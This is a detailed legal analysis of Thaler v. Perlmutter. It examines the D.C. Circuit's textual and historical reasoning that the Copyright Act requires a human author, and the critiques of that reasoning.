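# Thaler v. Perlmutter: the D.C. Circuit's ruling that a copyright author must be human

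## The picture, the application and the rules of copyright registration

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held on 18 March 2025 that the Copyright Act of 1976 protects a work only if a human being authored it in the first instance. Judge Millett wrote for a unanimous panel of three judges, and her full opinion is in Justia's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The panel upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose sole author, according to the applicant, was a machine. The Office had relied on its own human-authorship requirement, and the panel held that the Act itself imposes that requirement. The ruling still stands because the Supreme Court refused on 2 March 2026 to hear the case, as recorded in SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2026).

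Stephen Thaler is a computer scientist from Missouri who develops AI systems as a business and called one of them the Creativity Machine. He sued Shira Perlmutter in her official capacity as Register of Copyrights, the head of the Copyright Office. Ryan Abbott, who had been writing about creative computers and patent law since at least 2016, was Thaler's lawyer from the first filing to the last petition. The two had also brought similar test cases in patent law, filing applications that named an AI system as the inventor. The Supreme Court refused in 2023 to hear the American case, *Thaler v. Vidal*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* cites that case as a forerunner of the copyright petition.

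### The picture and the form

"A Recent Entrance to Paradise" is a two-dimensional image from 2012 that first appeared in public in May 2016. The caption in Smithsonian magazine's *U.S. Copyright Office Rules A.I. Art Can't Be Copyrighted* describes a floral landscape in purple and green. *Artwork Created by Artificial Intelligence (AI) Not Eligible for Copyright*, a note on the case by the law firm Sunstein, helps explain the title. It says the picture represents a "simulated near-death experience", in which an algorithm reworks existing pictures into hallucinatory ones for a fictional story about the afterlife. The picture's artistic merits played no part in the dispute. The examiner who first refused to register it told Abbott that a work's beauty, its market value, and the time and effort behind it are irrelevant under copyright law.

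The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022), which contains the agency papers the government filed with the trial court, includes the application form. Three entries on the form shaped the dispute that followed. It lists the author as "Creativity Machine" and the copyright claimant as Thaler, with his first name misspelled "Steven". It describes what the author created as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine".

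Since the claimant was not the listed author, Thaler's side also had to state on the form how he had acquired the copyright, and they gave two answers that do not fit together well. The transfer statement reads "Ownership of the machine", which presupposes that the machine first held a copyright and then passed it on. But the box for a work made for hire, ordinarily a work by an employee whose employer takes the copyright, is filled in "Yes", and a covering note asked the Office to register the picture on that basis for the machine's owner. The employer counts as the author of a work made for hire from the start, so on this theory no transfer was needed and Thaler's own name belonged in the author box.

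Abbott wanted to separate authorship from ownership, which copyright law normally joins, so that the Creativity Machine would be credited as the author and Thaler would own the copyright. Neither he nor Thaler ever asked for the machine to own anything. In the first request for reconsideration, Abbott wrote that an AI "should clearly not own copyright", since machines have no legal personality and cannot hold property.

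The application was filed on 3 November 2018, although Judge Millett's opinion gives the date as 19 May 2019. The November date appears twice on the form itself. The Review Board, the Copyright Office body that hears the last request to reconsider a refusal, also gave it in its letter of February 2022. Abbott gives the same date in Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Somebody at the court seems to have read the wrong line of the form. The opinion cites page 43 for its date, and page 43 of Brown Neri Smith & Khan's *Appellant's Appendix* (2024) is a sheet of the form with 19 May 2019 printed under the heading "Registration Decision Date". The court's reasoning does not depend on the filing date.

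### What copyright protects and what registration adds

Copyright gives its owner exclusive rights in a work, including the rights to copy and adapt it. The 1976 Act protects "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible medium, such as paper, canvas or a computer disk. To meet the originality requirement, the author need only have made the work independently, rather than copying it, and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Copyright does not protect ideas, methods or discoveries, so a second painter may use the first one's theme but may not reproduce the painting.

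Copyright exists as soon as a work is in fixed form, without any application. Under the Copyright Act, it "vests initially in the author or authors of the work". Ownership therefore depends on who the author is, but the Act does not define "author". Anyone else who claims a copyright must trace it back to the author, for example through a purchase or an inheritance. The exception is a work made for hire. When an employee makes something within the scope of the job, or the parties to certain kinds of commission agree in a signed document that the work is made for hire, the employer or commissioner is "considered the author" and owns the copyright from the outset. An ordinary copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Copyright in a work made for hire lasts for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner.

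Registration is a separate, later step in which the Copyright Office formally records a claim. An examiner checks that the work is the kind of thing copyright can cover and that the claim meets the Act's other legal and formal requirements, then issues a certificate or refuses registration. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief sets out the practical advantages of registration. The owner of a US work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Office has registered the claim or refused it. Registration before the infringement can be a condition of some kinds of monetary award, and the certificate serves in court as initial evidence that the copyright is valid. Because a refusal also allows an infringement suit, an applicant in Thaler's position could in principle have sued somebody for copying the picture and argued about authorship in that case, but Thaler challenged the refusal itself.

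Thaler had more at stake than a certificate. In *Memorandum Opinion*, the trial court's ruling in the case, Judge Beryl Howell (2023) explained that a certificate only confirms a copyright that already exists. So if the Office was right that copyright didn't protect this kind of picture, no copyright in it had ever existed, Thaler had nothing to own by any route, and anyone could copy the picture.

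The Office does not investigate how applicants make their works and generally accepts the facts they state, a rule set out in the Compendium, its published manual of registration practice. So it did not examine the words "created autonomously by machine", and quoted them in its first refusal letter as the ground for refusing. Abbott wrote that if Thaler had not mentioned the machine, the Office would have had no reason to object to the picture, and that a rule that works this way encourages people who control an AI to sign its output as their own. The complaint that opened the lawsuit added that Thaler could have listed his company as author without anyone knowing, since the Office does not require the name of a human creator for works made for hire.

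The Review Board replied that knowingly making a false statement of a material fact in an application is a crime, and that the Register can cancel a registration that proves invalid. This reasonably addresses deterrence but not detection, because penalties for false statements do little if the Office can't tell which statements are false. That is an enforcement problem, though, and has little bearing on what "author" means in the Act.

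### From refusal to the courts

An applicant has three months after a refusal to ask the Office to reconsider. The first request goes to the Registration Program, the part of the Office that examines claims. According to *Copyright Office Review Board Reaffirms that Human Authorship is a Prerequisite*, by the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, a different examiner considered Thaler's claim afresh at this stage. The second request goes to the Review Board, which consists of the Register of Copyrights and the Office's General Counsel, or people they designate, and a third member whom the Register appoints. The fee was $250 for a first request in 2019 and $700 for a second in 2020, according to the Office's reply sheets. The Board's decision cannot be appealed within the Office. It is "final agency action", which an applicant can challenge in a federal district court under the Administrative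 Procedure Act, the general statute on lawsuits against federal agencies.

Thaler went through every stage and made nearly the same case at each. Abbott conceded at once that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship", but argued that the rule requiring it was unconstitutional and had no support in the statute or the case law. He dismissed the nineteenth-century Supreme Court decisions behind the rule as "non-binding judicial opinions from the Gilded Age". He also cited the United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which covers computer-generated works that have no human author, and said that Ireland, India and New Zealand had followed its lead.

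The British example helps Thaler less than it first appears to. Under the 1988 Act, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person" who undertook the arrangements necessary for its creation, not the machine. Parliament also had to pass a special provision to make that person the author, and Congress has not passed one.

The Registration Program answered that Thaler had supplied no evidence of sufficient creative input by a human being. Abbott then submitted largely the same text again. After nearly 21 months, the Review Board told him that he could have won either by producing evidence that a person had authored the picture or by persuading the Office to depart from a century of case law, but that he had done neither.

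The dates, from the application to the end of the proceedings in the court of appeals, run as follows:

- **3 November 2018:** Abbott files the application for Thaler.
- **12 August 2019:** An examiner refuses it for lack of human authorship.
- **30 March 2020:** The Registration Program turns down the first request for reconsideration, which Abbott had signed in September 2019.
- **14 February 2022:** The Review Board turns down the second request, dated 27 May 2020.
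- **2 June 2022:** Thaler sues in the US District Court for the District of Columbia.
- **18 August 2023:** Judge Howell rules for the Office.
- **19 September 2024:** Judges Millett, Wilkins and Rogers of the D.C. Circuit hear argument on Thaler's appeal.
- **18 March 2025:** The three judges affirm the ruling, with Judge Millett writing.
- **12 May 2025:** The D.C. Circuit denies Thaler a rehearing, whether before the same panel or before the full court.

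The case never went to trial. Both sides asked Judge Howell for summary judgment, which a judge can grant on the papers when the parties dispute only the law. Howell explained that in a suit of this kind a district judge works much like an appeal court. The judge may set aside the agency's decision if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", and reviews it on the reasons the agency gave and the papers it had at the time. The parties generally cannot add new facts. No court took evidence on how the Creativity Machine worked or what Thaler had done with it, and his later attempts to describe a larger role for himself conflicted with the record, in which he had told the Office that the machine worked alone.

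The judges had more freedom on questions of law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about judicial deference to federal agencies, the Supreme Court had held that judges must "exercise independent judgment" about what a statute means. Judge Millett cited that decision at the start of her analysis. The panel could consider the Copyright Office's reading of the Act but was not bound by it, so the three judges had to decide for themselves what Congress meant in 1976 by "author".

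## The machine as author: what the text of the Copyright Act says

The Act does not define "author", so the panel inferred the word's meaning from the statute's other rules about authors. In the opinion, Judge Millett listed seven features of the Act that suit a human author but not a machine, and concluded that many of the Act's provisions "make sense only if an author is a human being".

The Copyright Office had made a similar argument in its appeal brief of 6 March 2024. According to Morgan Lewis' *Dueling Briefs Filed Over Human Authorship Requirement for US Copyright Registration* (2024), the Office said that the provisions on a copyright's "lifecycle" (its creation, transfer, duration and renewal) show that a human must take part in authoring the work.

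Some of the seven points are much stronger than others. A few concern owners or audiences more than authors, and statutory text that Judge Millett did not quote weakens some of the points.

### Owning the copyright

Section 201(a) gives the copyright to the author as soon as the work takes fixed form, so the author must be able to own property at that moment. A machine cannot own anything, and Judge Millett reasoned that "an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the statute".

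Thaler's side had accepted that premise since the first request for reconsideration. In *Appellant's Reply Brief*, Abbott and Lamoureux (2024) argued that the copyright should pass to Thaler as the machine's owner, much as fruit belongs to whoever owns the tree. They relied on § 204(a), which recognises transfers "by operation of law", meaning automatically, without a deed or a contract.

The Office answered that Thaler had the steps in the wrong order, because if a machine cannot be an author, no copyright exists to transfer. As an argument about the meaning of "author", this is circular, since it assumes that a machine cannot be one. But Thaler's theory also has a problem, because Section 201(a) gives the copyright to the author first. On his theory, the machine must therefore hold the copyright, at least for an instant, even though he agrees that it cannot.

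### Lifespan and the length of copyright

Section 302(a) ties the ordinary copyright term to the author's life. This was new in 1976, when Congress replaced a fixed term of 28 years, renewable for another 28, with the author's life plus 50 years. Congress added another 20 years in 1998. The U.S. Code's *Duration of copyright* reprints the House report on the 1976 bill, which records that the Register of Copyrights had come to see a life-based term as "the foundation of the entire bill". The lifespan rule is therefore central to the Act's design, which supports the court's reading.

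Judge Millett observed that machines "do not have 'lives'" and that people do not generally measure how long a machine works the way they measure a human life. She also cited the Copyright Office's duty under § 302(d) to keep records of authors' deaths.

The general rule fits the Creativity Machine badly. The 70 years start when the author dies, and it is unclear whether a computer program would die when Thaler switches it off, when somebody erases the last copy, or at some other point. Section 302(e) has a fallback for obscure authors. Once 95 years have passed since publication or 120 since creation, whichever comes first, anyone may presume that the author died at least 70 years ago if they obtain a certificate that the Copyright Office's records give no sign that the author is alive or died recently. But § 302(d) lets anyone with an interest in the copyright record a statement that the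 author is "still living". The machine's owner could keep filing such statements, and the copyright might never end, although the Constitution allows Congress to grant copyright only for "limited Times".

The Act has a second formula, in § 302(c), for works made for hire and for anonymous and pseudonymous works. Here are both formulas applied to invented cases:

| Work | Rule | Calculation | Last year of copyright |
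|---|---|---|---|
| By one human author, who dies in 2040 | Life plus 70 years | 2040 + 70 | 2110 |
| Made for hire, created in 2016, published in 2020 | 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first | 2020 + 95 = 2115; 2016 + 120 = 2136 | 2115 |
| Made for hire, created in 2016, never published | The same | 2016 + 120 | 2136 |

Section 305 of the Copyright Act, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*, extends every copyright term to 31 December of its final year.

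The second and third calculations don't depend on anyone's death. In the petition to the Supreme Court from Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan, Abbott described this term as "divorced from any lifespan" and took it as evidence that Congress had provided for nonhuman authors. Judge Millett drew the opposite conclusion because, in her reading, the period "approximates how long a human might live".

The House report gives some support to each of them. It supports the court on where the numbers came from. The original figures were 75 and 100 years, and the report explains that these special terms "approximate, on the average" the life-plus-50 term for other works. It also cites statistics that put the average equivalent of life plus 50 at between 70 and 76 years. When Congress lengthened the ordinary term by 20 years in 1998, it also added 20 years to the special terms. Strictly, the formula approximates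 a lifetime plus the decades of protection after it, rather than a lifetime alone, but Congress did derive it from human lifespans.

But the same report explains that Congress needed special terms partly for cases "where the 'author' is not an individual". This helps Thaler, although the report's own quotation marks around "author" suggest that the drafters considered this an unusual use of the word.

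Thaler is right about how the formula operates, and the court is right about its origin. The formula shows that Congress could set a term that doesn't depend on when anyone died, so duration alone can't exclude machines. A machine's work would still qualify for that term only if it were made for hire, anonymous or pseudonymous. An anonymous or pseudonymous work switches to the life-based term if the Copyright Office's records later identify the author, so Congress evidently expected the unidentified author to be a person. The definition of an anonymous work, however, requires only that "no natural person is identified as author".

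### Heirs, signatures, nationality and intention

Judge Millett called § 203 the Act's inheritance provision and wrote that machines have no surviving spouses or heirs. The section is mainly about canceling old deals, though. An author who has sold or licensed a copyright can take the rights back during a five-year period that usually opens 35 years after the deal. If the author has died by then, this "termination interest" belongs to the widow or widower and to any surviving children or grandchildren.

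The full section, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*, also covers authors who leave no family, whose termination interest goes to an executor, administrator, personal representative or trustee. This still doesn't suit a machine, which has no estate for an executor to manage. But § 203 also excludes works made for hire. Abbott argued in the petition that Congress did so because termination is largely meant to benefit an author's family, which a corporation or an AI would not have. His explanation is plausible for corporations, but the text gives no sign that Congress was also thinking of machines.

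The point about signatures is weaker. Judge Millett wrote that a transfer of copyright needs a document "signed by the owner" and that machines have no signatures. But Section 204(a) also accepts the signature of "such owner's duly authorized agent", and the owner need not be the author. A publisher that buys a novelist's copyright and later sells it must also sign, which it does through an employee. Judge Millett added that machines lack the legal capacity to give an authenticating signature. This objection is stronger because something without legal capacity cannot appoint an agent either, but it largely repeats the argument about owning property.

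She then turned to § 104(a), which protects unpublished works "without regard to the nationality or domicile of the author". Machines have neither a nationality nor a domicile, which is a person's permanent legal home. The provision is an odd one to rely on, because although the phrase implies that authors ordinarily have a nationality, the rule makes nationality irrelevant, so an author without one loses nothing. As Abbott (2026) pointed out in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Congress referred elsewhere, in defining a "United States work", to authors that are "legal entities with headquarters in the United States".

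Sixth, section 101 defines a joint work as one that two or more authors prepare "with the intention that their contributions be merged" into a single whole, and machines, according to Judge Millett, "lack minds and do not intend anything". The definition applies only to collaborations, and Thaler's application named a single author. The Act doesn't require a sole author to intend the result, and judges have protected accidental results. The petition quotes Judge Frank in *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), who considered a copyist who changes a picture by accident because of bad eyesight or fright at a clap of thunder. After producing such a variation, the copyist "may adopt it as his and copyright it".

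Judge Frank's example helps Thaler only a little, because the copyist looks at the accident and decides to keep it, which also takes a mind. If Judge Millett was right that machines lack minds, the Creativity Machine could not adopt an accidental picture, just as it could not plan a joint one.

### Machines as tools

Judge Millett's last point was that every time the Act discusses machines, the context indicates that they are "tools, not authors". Her best example is § 117, which lets people copy a computer program in some circumstances, such as when running it on a machine requires a copy. Under that section a machine has an owner, who can have it maintained, serviced or repaired, and the Act has no comparable provisions for authors.

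Her other examples are less clear. She noted that the Act gives "machine", "device" and "process" a single definition, which the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* words as "one now known or later developed". This confirms that the term covers machines invented after 1976, such as Thaler's, but it doesn't mention tools. She also cited § 102(a) as an example of machines assisting authors. Under that section, *Subject matter of copyright*, a work qualifies for protection if people can perceive, reproduce or communicate it "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A film projector, for example, helps an audience see a film that the author has already finished.

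The general observation holds despite these examples. None of the sections Judge Millett cited treats a machine as an author, and in his Supreme Court briefs Thaler did not identify one that does. He relied there on provisions about corporations and other legal entities.

### Replacing "author" with "machine"

To test Thaler's reading, Judge Millett replaced "author" with "machine" in the Act. The statute would then refer to a machine's "children", "widow", "domicile" and "nationality". The definition of a joint work would require a machine to have *mens rea*, a legal term for a state of mind. "Machine" would also mean an author in some sections and an author's tool in others, although courts presume that a word keeps one meaning throughout a statute. The Copyright Office had suggested a version of this test in its appeal brief. In a passage that Law360 quoted, its lawyers wrote that the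 provisions on life, family and contracts would be "nonsensical" if they applied to a machine.

Judge Millett's test substitutes "machine" for "author", but Thaler argued that authors can include machines, not that the two words mean the same thing. A property law may have a section on landowners' widows. Companies can still own land under that law; the section just doesn't apply to them. Substituting "corporation" would also produce absurd results, since corporations have no widows or grandchildren, yet the Act treats a corporation as the author of a work made for hire.

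*Thaler v. Perlmutter: Human Authors at the Center of Copyright?*, a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, makes a similar criticism. It agrees that replacing "author" with "machine", "monkey" or "forest" makes little sense, but finds the further step of limiting authors to natural persons "not obviously convincing".

The substitution does establish that the drafters of these sections were thinking of people. Abbott conceded this in the Supreme Court and called it "unremarkable", because many authors have historically been natural persons and the statute reflects that. His reply brief gave this response to the provisions on lifespan and heirs, but it did not answer the points about signatures, intention and tools. That omission lends some support to the criticism in the U.S. Department of Justice's brief that Thaler "fails to grapple with the court of appeals' statutory analysis".

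### The dictionary and the missing restriction

Thaler also relied on the ordinary meaning of "author", citing the 2023 Merriam-Webster dictionary. It defines an author as "one that originates or creates something", which is broad enough to include a machine. Judge Millett replied that interpreting a statute takes more than "finding a sympathetic dictionary definition". A judge has to determine how Congress used the word in this particular law, and the surrounding provisions are better evidence of that than a general definition. She could have added that a dictionary from 2023 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1976.

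The government offered its own ordinary meaning of "author", quoting *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), in which the Supreme Court described an author as "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". This doesn't settle much, because that dispute was between a sculptor and the organisation that had commissioned the sculpture, and it didn't raise the question of whether the creator had to be human.

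Thaler argued more broadly that the Act does not expressly restrict authorship to human beings. According to the petition, § 102(a) requires only an original work of authorship. Section 102(b) lists what copyright does not cover, such as ideas. Abbott argued that since Congress wrote these limits but none against nonhuman creators, the omission was "a clear choice".

This inference is doubtful because § 102(b) lists parts of a work that stay free for others to use, whoever the author is. Such a list wouldn't naturally include a rule about who can be an author. And if "author" already meant a human creator in 1976, Congress had no reason to add the word "human".

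Thaler has better evidence in § 201(e), which protects authors against governments that try to seize their copyrights. Congress wrote "individual author" there and in § 304, which covers older works. If every author were a human being, the word "individual" would be unnecessary. Congress most likely wanted to exclude the companies and other employers that count as authors of works made for hire. That doesn't support machine authorship, but it suggests that the drafters did not think "author" by itself always meant a human.

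### Originality

Abbott's other main argument relied on *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that originality is the *sine qua non*, or indispensable condition, of copyright and requires only an "extremely low" level of creativity. Abbott accused the Copyright Office of replacing originality with humanity as that condition. Judge Howell had used the phrase *sine qua non* for human creativity. Abbott added that the picture would undoubtedly have qualified if Thaler had made it himself without a computer.

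Thaler may well be right that the picture is original, but that doesn't settle who can be an author, because the originality test concerns what the author did and so presupposes one. This is a problem for his petition, where he asserts that the picture "owes its origin" to him and was the product of "the independent efforts of the author". His application had named the Creativity Machine as the author. If "the author" means Thaler, the argument concerns his own contribution, which the court declined to consider. If it means the machine, he is assuming that a machine can be an author, which is what he needed to prove.

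In a related argument, Abbott relied on *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), where the Supreme Court refused to consider a designer's "design methods, purposes, and reasons". He concluded that the Office may not refuse protection because of how a work was made. The government answered that the case concerned when the decoration on a useful article (an object with a practical function) can have its own copyright, and that it has no bearing on whether a machine is an author. Abbott acknowledged in the petition that the Court was interpreting specific language about useful articles, so his argument required extending the decision well beyond that subject.

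Bishop (2026), a law professor who filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the Supreme Court, took a position between the two sides. She agreed that human creativity is essential but argued that under *Feist* "the tiniest amount will suffice". Her approach could help many people who make things with software, but it would not help an applicant whose form credits the whole work to a machine.

The panel did not discuss originality, as the Kluwer post also noted. Section 102(a) protects "original works of authorship", and Judge Millett interpreted "authorship" without interpreting "original". Her result probably didn't depend on originality, but a paragraph on *Feist* would have answered an argument that Thaler later made in the Supreme Court.

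### The married women and the Act as a whole

After listing the seven points, Judge Millett conceded that none of the provisions states a condition that every author must meet. A person with no children, domicile or ordinary signature can still be an author, and people whom the law once barred from owning property could be authors too.

Her example was married women who wrote books in the nineteenth century. Coverture gave a husband control of his wife's legal affairs, so these women could not own copyrights, but their books were still eligible for protection. In *Belford, Clarke & Co. v. Scribner* (1892), a case about the infringement of one such copyright, the Supreme Court recognised a Mrs. Terhune as the author of her book although, as a married woman, she could not own property.

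This seems to conflict with Judge Millett's earlier statement that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author. The two are compatible if the earlier statement concerns only the present Act, since Mrs. Terhune wrote under an older one. Still, the example helps Thaler more than Judge Millett acknowledges. The law recognised Mrs. Terhune as an author and protected her work even though she could not own the copyright, and Thaler was asking for the same arrangement for the Creativity Machine. Mrs. Terhune was human, but the inability to own property was supposed to be a reason for thinking that authors must be human, and it isn't one if a human author could also be unable to own property.

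Judge Millett answered that the provisions, read together, are best understood as making humanity "a necessary condition for authorship". A machine lacks all the attributes that the Act associates with authors, whereas Mrs. Terhune lacked one. Reading the provisions together is legitimate, but the argument's force depends on how independent the seven points are, and the ones about property and signatures both concern legal capacity. A corporation has that capacity and can own a copyright, sign through an agent and have a headquarters. The attributes it most clearly lacks are a natural life and a family, and for works made for hire Congress replaced the lifespan rule with § 302(c) and made the termination rule in § 203 inapplicable.

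Emory Law's *Human and Nonhuman Authorship in Thaler v. Perlmutter* bases its criticism on these adjustments. It argues that if Coca-Cola or the State of Georgia can be an author, the court's central line of reasoning is on "weaker footing". The Kluwer post likewise faults the court for "glossing over" how the Act's rules on duration and inheritance treat works made for hire. Both nevertheless agree that Thaler should lose. Emory's article gives the simpler reason, which is that one exception in a statute does not require courts to create another. Congress can treat employers as authors for practical reasons, such as keeping ownership of a film in one place, without treating software the same way.

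On this view, the textual argument survives in a narrower form. The Act does allow for authors that are not human beings, but Congress provided for them expressly and supplied the rules they would need, including a copyright term that doesn't depend on an author's death. It supplied no such rules for machines. If a court accepted the Creativity Machine as an ordinary author under § 201(a), it would have to decide for itself when the machine's life ended and who could exercise its termination rights. Congress made those choices in detail for every other author in the Act.

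## The Copyright Office's practice before 1976 and what Congress was taken to accept

Judge Millett supported her reading of the text with a historical argument. She wrote that the Copyright Office already understood "author" to mean a human being before 1976, and that Congress adopted that understanding when it used the word again in the new Act. This argument is most useful for the Act's provisions on employers, which leave some doubt about whether "author" always meant a human. A settled practice before 1976 would reduce that doubt.

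Judges often presume that when a legislature reuses a word that has an accepted legal meaning, it wants to keep that meaning. Judge Millett took her version of the rule from *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023), under which a court infers that Congress adopted an agency's interpretation "when a term's meaning was well-settled". That condition is demanding, and the Supreme Court refused to draw the inference in *Sackett* itself, a dispute over which wetlands federal clean-water law covers. Thaler's case therefore depends on how firm the Copyright Office's position was by October 1976, when the new Act became law, and on whether Congress could have known about it.

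### The Register's question

The oldest evidence is an annual report to Congress by Abraham Kaminstein, then Register of Copyrights, published in 1966. He wrote that "difficult questions of authorship are emerging" as computers develop. He thought the "crucial question" was whether a work was "basically one of human authorship", with the computer as "an assisting instrument". Judge Millett's quotation ends there, but the U.S. Department of Justice's brief quotes the rest of the sentence, which gives the alternative that the traditional elements of authorship "were actually conceived and executed not by man but by a machine".

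Kaminstein did not spell out what the Office would do with a work of that kind. The government's lawyers inferred in their brief that it would be ineligible, which is a natural reading. A blog post by Boucher quotes a much later report in which the Copyright Office instead concluded from the same passage that there is no one-size-fits-all answer.

The *Annual Report of the Examining Division, Copyright Office* (1965), an internal document that Judge Millett did not cite, is better evidence. It records that the examiners had once received an application for a musical composition created by computer, and that in fiscal 1965 they also received claims for an abstract drawing and various compilations that were the "work" of computers. The examiners explained that they could not refuse a work merely because somebody had used a computer to make it, since a typed manuscript can be copyrighted and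 a typewriter is also a machine. But they expected that many applications would not reveal "the true nature of the authorship", and that the Office would therefore register some works it would have refused "if the actual facts had been known".

The examiners could only have expected to refuse such works if they already treated human authorship as a condition of registration. They also noticed, more than fifty years before Abbott complained of it, that applicants can easily evade a rule enforced through the application form. A weakness of this evidence is that the examiners were reporting to the Librarian of Congress, and nothing suggests that the members of Congress who voted on the 1976 Act had read their report.

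### The manual of 1973

The first edition of the Compendium, dated 1973, allows copyright claims only in materials that "owe their origin to a human agent". Judge Millett treated this as the formal adoption of the human-authorship requirement and wrote that the Office had "updated its regulations" to include it.

"Regulations" is too strong a word for the Compendium. The preface to an earlier version, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Compendium of Copyright Office Practices* (1967), describes it as an office manual, mainly for staff, and warns that it "is not a book of 'rules' to be followed". The Office expected to revise its practices constantly. In 1967 it had not yet written the part on Class G, its category for works of art, where the "human agent" wording later appeared. That wording was thus less than ten years old when Congress acted in 1976, and perhaps only three.

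The Compendium's status has not changed since. In a notice about the third edition, the U.S. Copyright Office (2021) called it an "administrative manual". A note published with the Office's *Compendium I & II* cites *Kugel v. United States*, a 1991 D.C. Circuit decision, for the principle that internal manuals do not have the force of law.

Abbott stressed this in the Supreme Court, where he argued that the Office had derived its requirement from its own "nonbinding agency materials". Judge Millett used the Compendium as evidence of what a word meant to the people who worked with it, and evidence doesn't need the force of law. The objection would be serious if the court had treated the Compendium as binding on Thaler. But the Compendium's informality does make it harder to assume that Congress knew about the rule. The government relied on *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), in which the Supreme Court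 presumed that Congress had accepted "pre-existing regulatory interpretations" of a term it repeated. In that case Congress had copied a definition of disability that formal regulations already interpreted, and such regulations are much more conspicuous than a sentence in a staff manual.

Congress also changed the wording. The 1973 passage explained what could count as the "writing of an author", a phrase from the 1909 copyright statute that Congress replaced in 1976 with "original works of authorship". Congress kept the word "author", which is the one that matters here. But the 1976 Act thoroughly rewrote copyright law, so the presumption that old meanings carried over is somewhat weaker than it would be for a routine re-enactment.

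The U.S. Copyright Office's *Compendium II* (1984) requires that a work "owe its origin to a human being" and excludes anything that nature, plants or animals produce by themselves. It is good evidence that the Office was consistent, but Congress could not have relied on this or any later edition in 1976.

### The commission on new technology

Congress had set up a commission in 1974 to study photocopying and computers, the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). Its assignment included "the creation of new works" by automatic systems. In Judge Millett's view, the presumption that Congress had adopted the Office's interpretation applied "with double force" because the commission Congress had chosen to study the issue reached the same conclusion.

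She began with the commission's meetings, summaries of which the Library of Congress published before the Act passed. She cited five, held between November 1975 and June 1976, at which no member suggested that computers were authors rather than tools. Mostly IP History's *Transcribed Proceedings of CONTU* lists the subjects of those meetings as photocopying, databases, the economics of publishing and, at the last two, whether copyright should protect software. According to the same list, the commission first considered a report from its subcommittee on new works in November 1976, a month after the Act became law. The members had little reason to discuss whether a program could be an author while they were considering these other subjects, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought.

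CONTU's *Final Report*, approved in July 1978, found "no reasonable basis for considering that a computer in any way contributes authorship". It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument" that does only what somebody directs it to do. Judge Millett acknowledged that the report appeared two years after the Act, but wrote that it "reflects the state of play" in 1976. That is fair as a description of general opinion, since the commission was already at work in 1976 and computers had changed little by 1978. But it doesn't show that Congress had the commission's conclusion in mind.

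A larger difficulty is that calling the computer inert is a claim about machines, and the court needed a claim about the meaning of "author". Just before that passage, the commissioners wrote that the capacity for "artificial intelligence" had "not yet come to pass". They cited a letter from John McCarthy, director of Stanford University's AI laboratory, for the suggestion that the subject was "too speculative to consider at this time". If the commission denied authorship to computers only because the computers of 1978 could not create anything independently, then a machine that could do so would reopen the question. Judge Millett moved quickly from one claim to the other, writing that computers "were not considered to be capable of acting as authors" when the Act passed and concluding that the human meaning of "author" was well settled. But people in 1976 could have agreed about what computers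 could do without having settled how the law would treat a more capable one.

Other parts of the report, which she did not quote, support her conclusion better. CONTU wrote that whether a work qualifies for copyright depends on "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced". It thought Kaminstein's question might have come from a worry about works that should not be copyrightable "because they had no human author". According to a footnote, when somebody submitted music composed with a computer, the Copyright Office's examiners asked for specific information about its authorship and registered the piece only if the applicant had exercised "sufficient control over the production of the work". These passages do concern the law, and the commissioners seem to have assumed that an author had to be human. Because they had a low opinion of computers, they did not have to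 defend that assumption.

The court's account ends with the 1980 amendment, in which Congress revised the Act's provision on computer programs and left the provisions on authorship alone. This followed the advice of the commission, CONTU, whose *Final Report* had recommended several changes to the law on programs and databases but none for works made with computers. Congress had the report by 1980, so the amendment is stronger evidence that it accepted the commission's view than anything from 1976. But the actions of a later Congress can't establish what an earlier one meant. The advice was also provisional, because the commissioners had said that no action was necessary "at this time" and had asked Congress and the Copyright Office to keep watching how computers affected the creation of works.

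### How settled the meaning was

Congress's decision to set up a commission can also be used as evidence against the court's reading. The commissioners explained that the revision bill then before Congress did not deal with the problems that photocopying and computers raised for "the authorship, distribution, and use" of copyrighted works. Congress referred those problems to the commission and passed the Act without waiting for its findings. A reader could reasonably infer that Congress had left the question of computer-made works open.

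That inference isn't compelling either. The commission's task was to recommend changes, and a legislature may know what its rule is and still ask experts whether to change it. But Judge Millett mentioned the commission's creation only as a reason to trust its conclusions, and did not consider whether Congress would have needed a commission if the question had been settled.

The Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional agency that advised on scientific and technical matters, later criticised the commission's reasoning. *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information*, its April 1986 report, calls it "misleading" to think of programs as inert in the way that cameras and typewriters are. The agency's analysts argued that the comparison "begs the question" of whether an interactive program is a co-creator rather than an instrument. They wrote that it was "still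 an open question" whether a programmed computer differs from other tools of creation.

The analysts illustrated the problem with an imaginary music program called Minstrel. It picks random notes and arranges them into pieces according to a set of rules. A composer selects a piece and improves it, and the program incorporates the improvements into its rules before it starts again, so in a sense it learns the composer's taste. The analysts asked who the author of the resulting études was, and listed the composer, the programmer and the program as candidates. They warned that if Congress did not settle such questions, the courts would have to, with little guidance.

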